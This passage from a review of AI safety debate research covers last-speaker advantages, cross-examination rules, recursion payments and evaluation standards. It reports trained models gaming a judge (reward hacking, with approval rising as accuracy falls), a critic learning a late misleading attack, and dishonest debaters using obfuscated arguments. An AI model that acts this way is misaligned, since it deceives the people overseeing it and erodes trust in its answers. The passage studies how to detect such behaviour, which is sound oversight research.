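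This is the last-speaker advantage that worried the OpenAI team in 2019 and that simultaneous moves were meant to remove. The MATS researchers suggested simultaneous final statements as one remedy. They ran each set-up only once, so their accuracy figures need to be replicated. The trick is better supported, since they saw it with both judges they tried.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind in August 2026, compared debate with the usual practice of training one model on another model's approval. Under the usual practice, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy in mathematics rose briefly and then fell. With debate training, both could rise. In another 2026 experiment, which imitated training by choosing the best of many samples, extra rounds protected against overfitting to the judge, and improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about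 as well as improving both sides. If that last result holds up, much of the benefit may come from having any competent critic, and self-play may matter less than the 2018 proposal assumed.

### Recursion and cross-examination with models

Recursion has had at least one test with language models. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with models trained by reinforcement learning. They used long reading tasks with verifiable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still ran into misaligned incentives. This single study of one recursive format gives no direct evidence about OpenAI's 2020 rules, in which debaters dispute claims and pay to choose a branch.

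None of the experiments described here has run OpenAI's version of cross-examination with models, which is a little surprising because the rule was designed for them. Questioning a saved copy of a model debater means keeping the transcript up to a certain point and asking the model a question from there. Michael's judges could question debaters, but the debaters knew everything that had happened since their earlier statements and could change what they claimed to have meant. The free-text experiments also had less need for the rule, because it was recursion that had made vague wording such a serious problem.

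*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, recommends cross-examination based on American policy debate, where a speaker faces three minutes of questions after each main speech. Because that speaker remembers the whole debate so far, this would do less to prevent shifting definitions than questioning a saved copy would. Policy debate also bans new arguments in the closing speeches and gives the last word to the side that has to prove its case. Both rules would have blocked the MATS critic's late attack. The post's author found the 2020 writeups only after publishing and added a note saying they would have been worth knowing about.

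Replies to the post were sceptical of borrowing much more from human debating. One researcher pointed out that policy debaters must fit a whole case into a speech, while AI debate was meant to explore arguments too large for anyone to state in full. The same researcher suggested dealing with the late attack through recursion payments, and credited the idea to Barnes and Christiano. If the critic raised something false in the last round, the proposer could pay for another. This suggestion, which nobody in the discussion had tested, is the only clear case of this later work borrowing from the 2020 rules.

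### Beating a baseline or being right nearly every time

Debate has usually been measured against consultancy, and by that comparison it has done well whenever the judge couldn't read the text. It beat consultancy by about ten points in Michael's human debates, with Khan's human judges and on the COVID-19 claims. None of those results meets the OpenAI team's standard of more than 90% correct verdicts. Michael's 84% over 154 debates is compatible with a true figure between about 78% and 90%, so even the upper end of that range doesn't clearly pass.

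Barnes argued for the stricter measure in 2025, in the discussion of prover-estimator debate. She wanted experiments to use better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether the judge got the right answer "with very high reliability." Looking for a statistically significant gain over a baseline requires many debates, she wrote, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and thought this had discouraged people from studying the details. Another participant said that a high standard set OpenAI's experiments apart from some of their successors.

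The reading tasks also make the stricter measure hard to apply. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions are arguable or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Researchers can't use such questions to test whether a format is right 99% of the time.

Still, a baseline can show whether the opponent adds anything, which a high score alone can't. Parrish's judges were right nearly 75% of the time with no arguments. The choice of judges can also matter as much as the rules. In Michael's human debates, every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, so someone who kept only those judges could claim to have met OpenAI's standard without improving the format.

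Neither a ten-point gain nor a 95% success rate against the same debaters rules out the possibility that the dishonest side played badly. Michael and colleagues say that their debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies or may have given up too soon. The MATS critic learned its late attack only through training, so a test of untrained models could easily have missed it. The MATS judge also became less accurate while the proposed solutions improved, which suggests also measuring whether the trained model gives better answers without a debate. The 2018 proposal was for a system that would answer without one.

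In the same 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau said he expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser ones, so he thinks the value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that transfer more reliable. He also proposed a dataset that would be harder than reading stories. The debaters see a proof from a textbook, the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's route is more natural. Pfau thought it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a claim.
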